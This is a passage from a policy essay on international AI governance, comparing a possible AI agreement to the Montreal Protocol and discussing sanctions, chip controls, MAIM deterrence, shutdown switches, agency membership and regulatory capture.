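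The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and its fund could both work as models for an AI agreement. Members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, and a fund could pay for access to existing models, which is what most governments without a frontier lab want. But chemical companies had substitutes to sell, while a lab that stopped developing a better model would have only its existing one. Cheating on the Protocol was also easier to detect than secret AI training would be, because banned chemicals can be measured in the air and AI training leaves no such trace. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of a banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

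### What could anyone do to a major power?

Sanctions did not stop North Korea, one of the world's poorest and most isolated countries, from building more nuclear weapons. They would be harder to use against the United States or China, because the countries imposing them would lose a large share of their trade. China has shown that it can retaliate by restricting rare earths.

Cutting off chips would hurt more. The United States can already do this to China, although less effectively each year as Huawei grows. Nobody could easily do it to the United States, because American companies design most of the chips and the main foreign suppliers are in allied countries.

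Sabotage is a more drastic option. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power will let a rival get far ahead in AI, because a rival that lost control of its system would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate everyone else. A threatened state will therefore disable the rival's project before it succeeds, first through cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Because both sides know this, they hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

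MAIM is attractive because it needs neither trust nor a signed treaty, and it would slow both sides. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but argues that it is unlikely to stop AI progress permanently and that it risks military escalation. The paper also warns that if labs became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

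MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power can retaliate after it is attacked, but under MAIM a state must strike before its rival succeeds, with incomplete information about what is happening inside a lab. It may start a war over an ordinary commercial system if it acts too early, or find that the rival has already copied the model to other sites if it waits too long. MIRI argued in April 2025 that the idea would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

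An agreement could make this less dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that states could define which AI capabilities would alarm them and ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Each side could then see more clearly what the other was doing and would know what might provoke an attack.

Scher and colleagues also mention that the United States and China could install shutdown switches in each other's chip clusters. Either country could then permanently disable the other's clusters to stop a violation. This would be safer than bombing, but it could disrupt hospitals, banks and armed forces, which increasingly depend on AI. The Chinese government summoned Nvidia over a suspected remote shutdown function in one chip, so it is unlikely to welcome one in every large data centre.

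The most credible penalty for breaking a pause is that the other power resumes training. That threat fails if the violator can get too far ahead before anyone notices. According to Kumari, Amodei similarly thinks an agreement must either have strong verification or be limited enough that breaking it would not bring an overwhelming military advantage. An agency could help with verification by giving both governments early evidence that they trusted, even though it could punish neither.

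### Should the agency belong to the United Nations?

If every country joined the agency, labs would have fewer places to escape the rules. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. Smaller countries might also accept inspectors from an agency they belonged to more readily than inspectors from Washington or Beijing.

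The argument for a small group is that it can agree faster. Only three countries negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty, while a conference of about 40 spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Rules on AI would also need frequent changes, which is why Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in them. But France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban, and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

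The two approaches can be combined. The United States and China could agree on the first limits, and other countries could then join an agency with its own treaty, budget and governing board. The IAEA has this structure, and it reports to the UN but is not run by the General Assembly. The United States currently opposes any global regulator of AI, so even this would require it to change its policy. It might, however, accept a US-China treaty more easily than an existing UN body.

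Taiwan could take part without signing as a state. It is not a member of the NPT, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

### Who would control the controllers?

Kumari, writing from New Delhi, warns that other countries may have to live with systems shaped by decisions they did not make. The MIRI draft treaty would formalize that arrangement. Members outside the Executive Council could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them, and its own amendments would take effect without anyone else's consent. At first, this would allow the United States and China to rewrite every other member's obligations.

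Countries could refuse to join, but in most cases members could not then sell them AI chips, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips, including the processors in most phones and laptops. The Council's members would pay for the technical body, so poorer countries would avoid the cost but have no vote.

The Montreal Protocol offers a fairer model. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the committee that runs its fund, and if they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a majority in each group. An AI agency could use a similar rule for its budget and for access to existing models, while the two powers keep a veto over the compute limits. Countries that supply chips could ask for seats, since the limits would not work without their cooperation.

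An agency could also concentrate power in the companies it was supposed to restrain. Sinha cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries tend to capture their regulators and use the rules for their own benefit. Sinha writes that if every strong model needed a certificate, the ranking of companies would be fixed on the day the system began. A strict limit on training would have the same effect, because OpenAI and Anthropic could still sell models that no newcomer could legally match.

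Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse powers to monitor training and keep track of researchers. But they think having no agreement would be worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. The new surveillance would be much harder to justify if nobody can build and control such a system soon.

The danger also depends on the agency's design. An inspectorate that can only forbid large training runs has much less power than a shared laboratory with a monopoly on the strongest AI, because the laboratory's directors could use that AI against their own member states. The laboratory would therefore need stronger outside control, including auditors who answer to someone other than its board.
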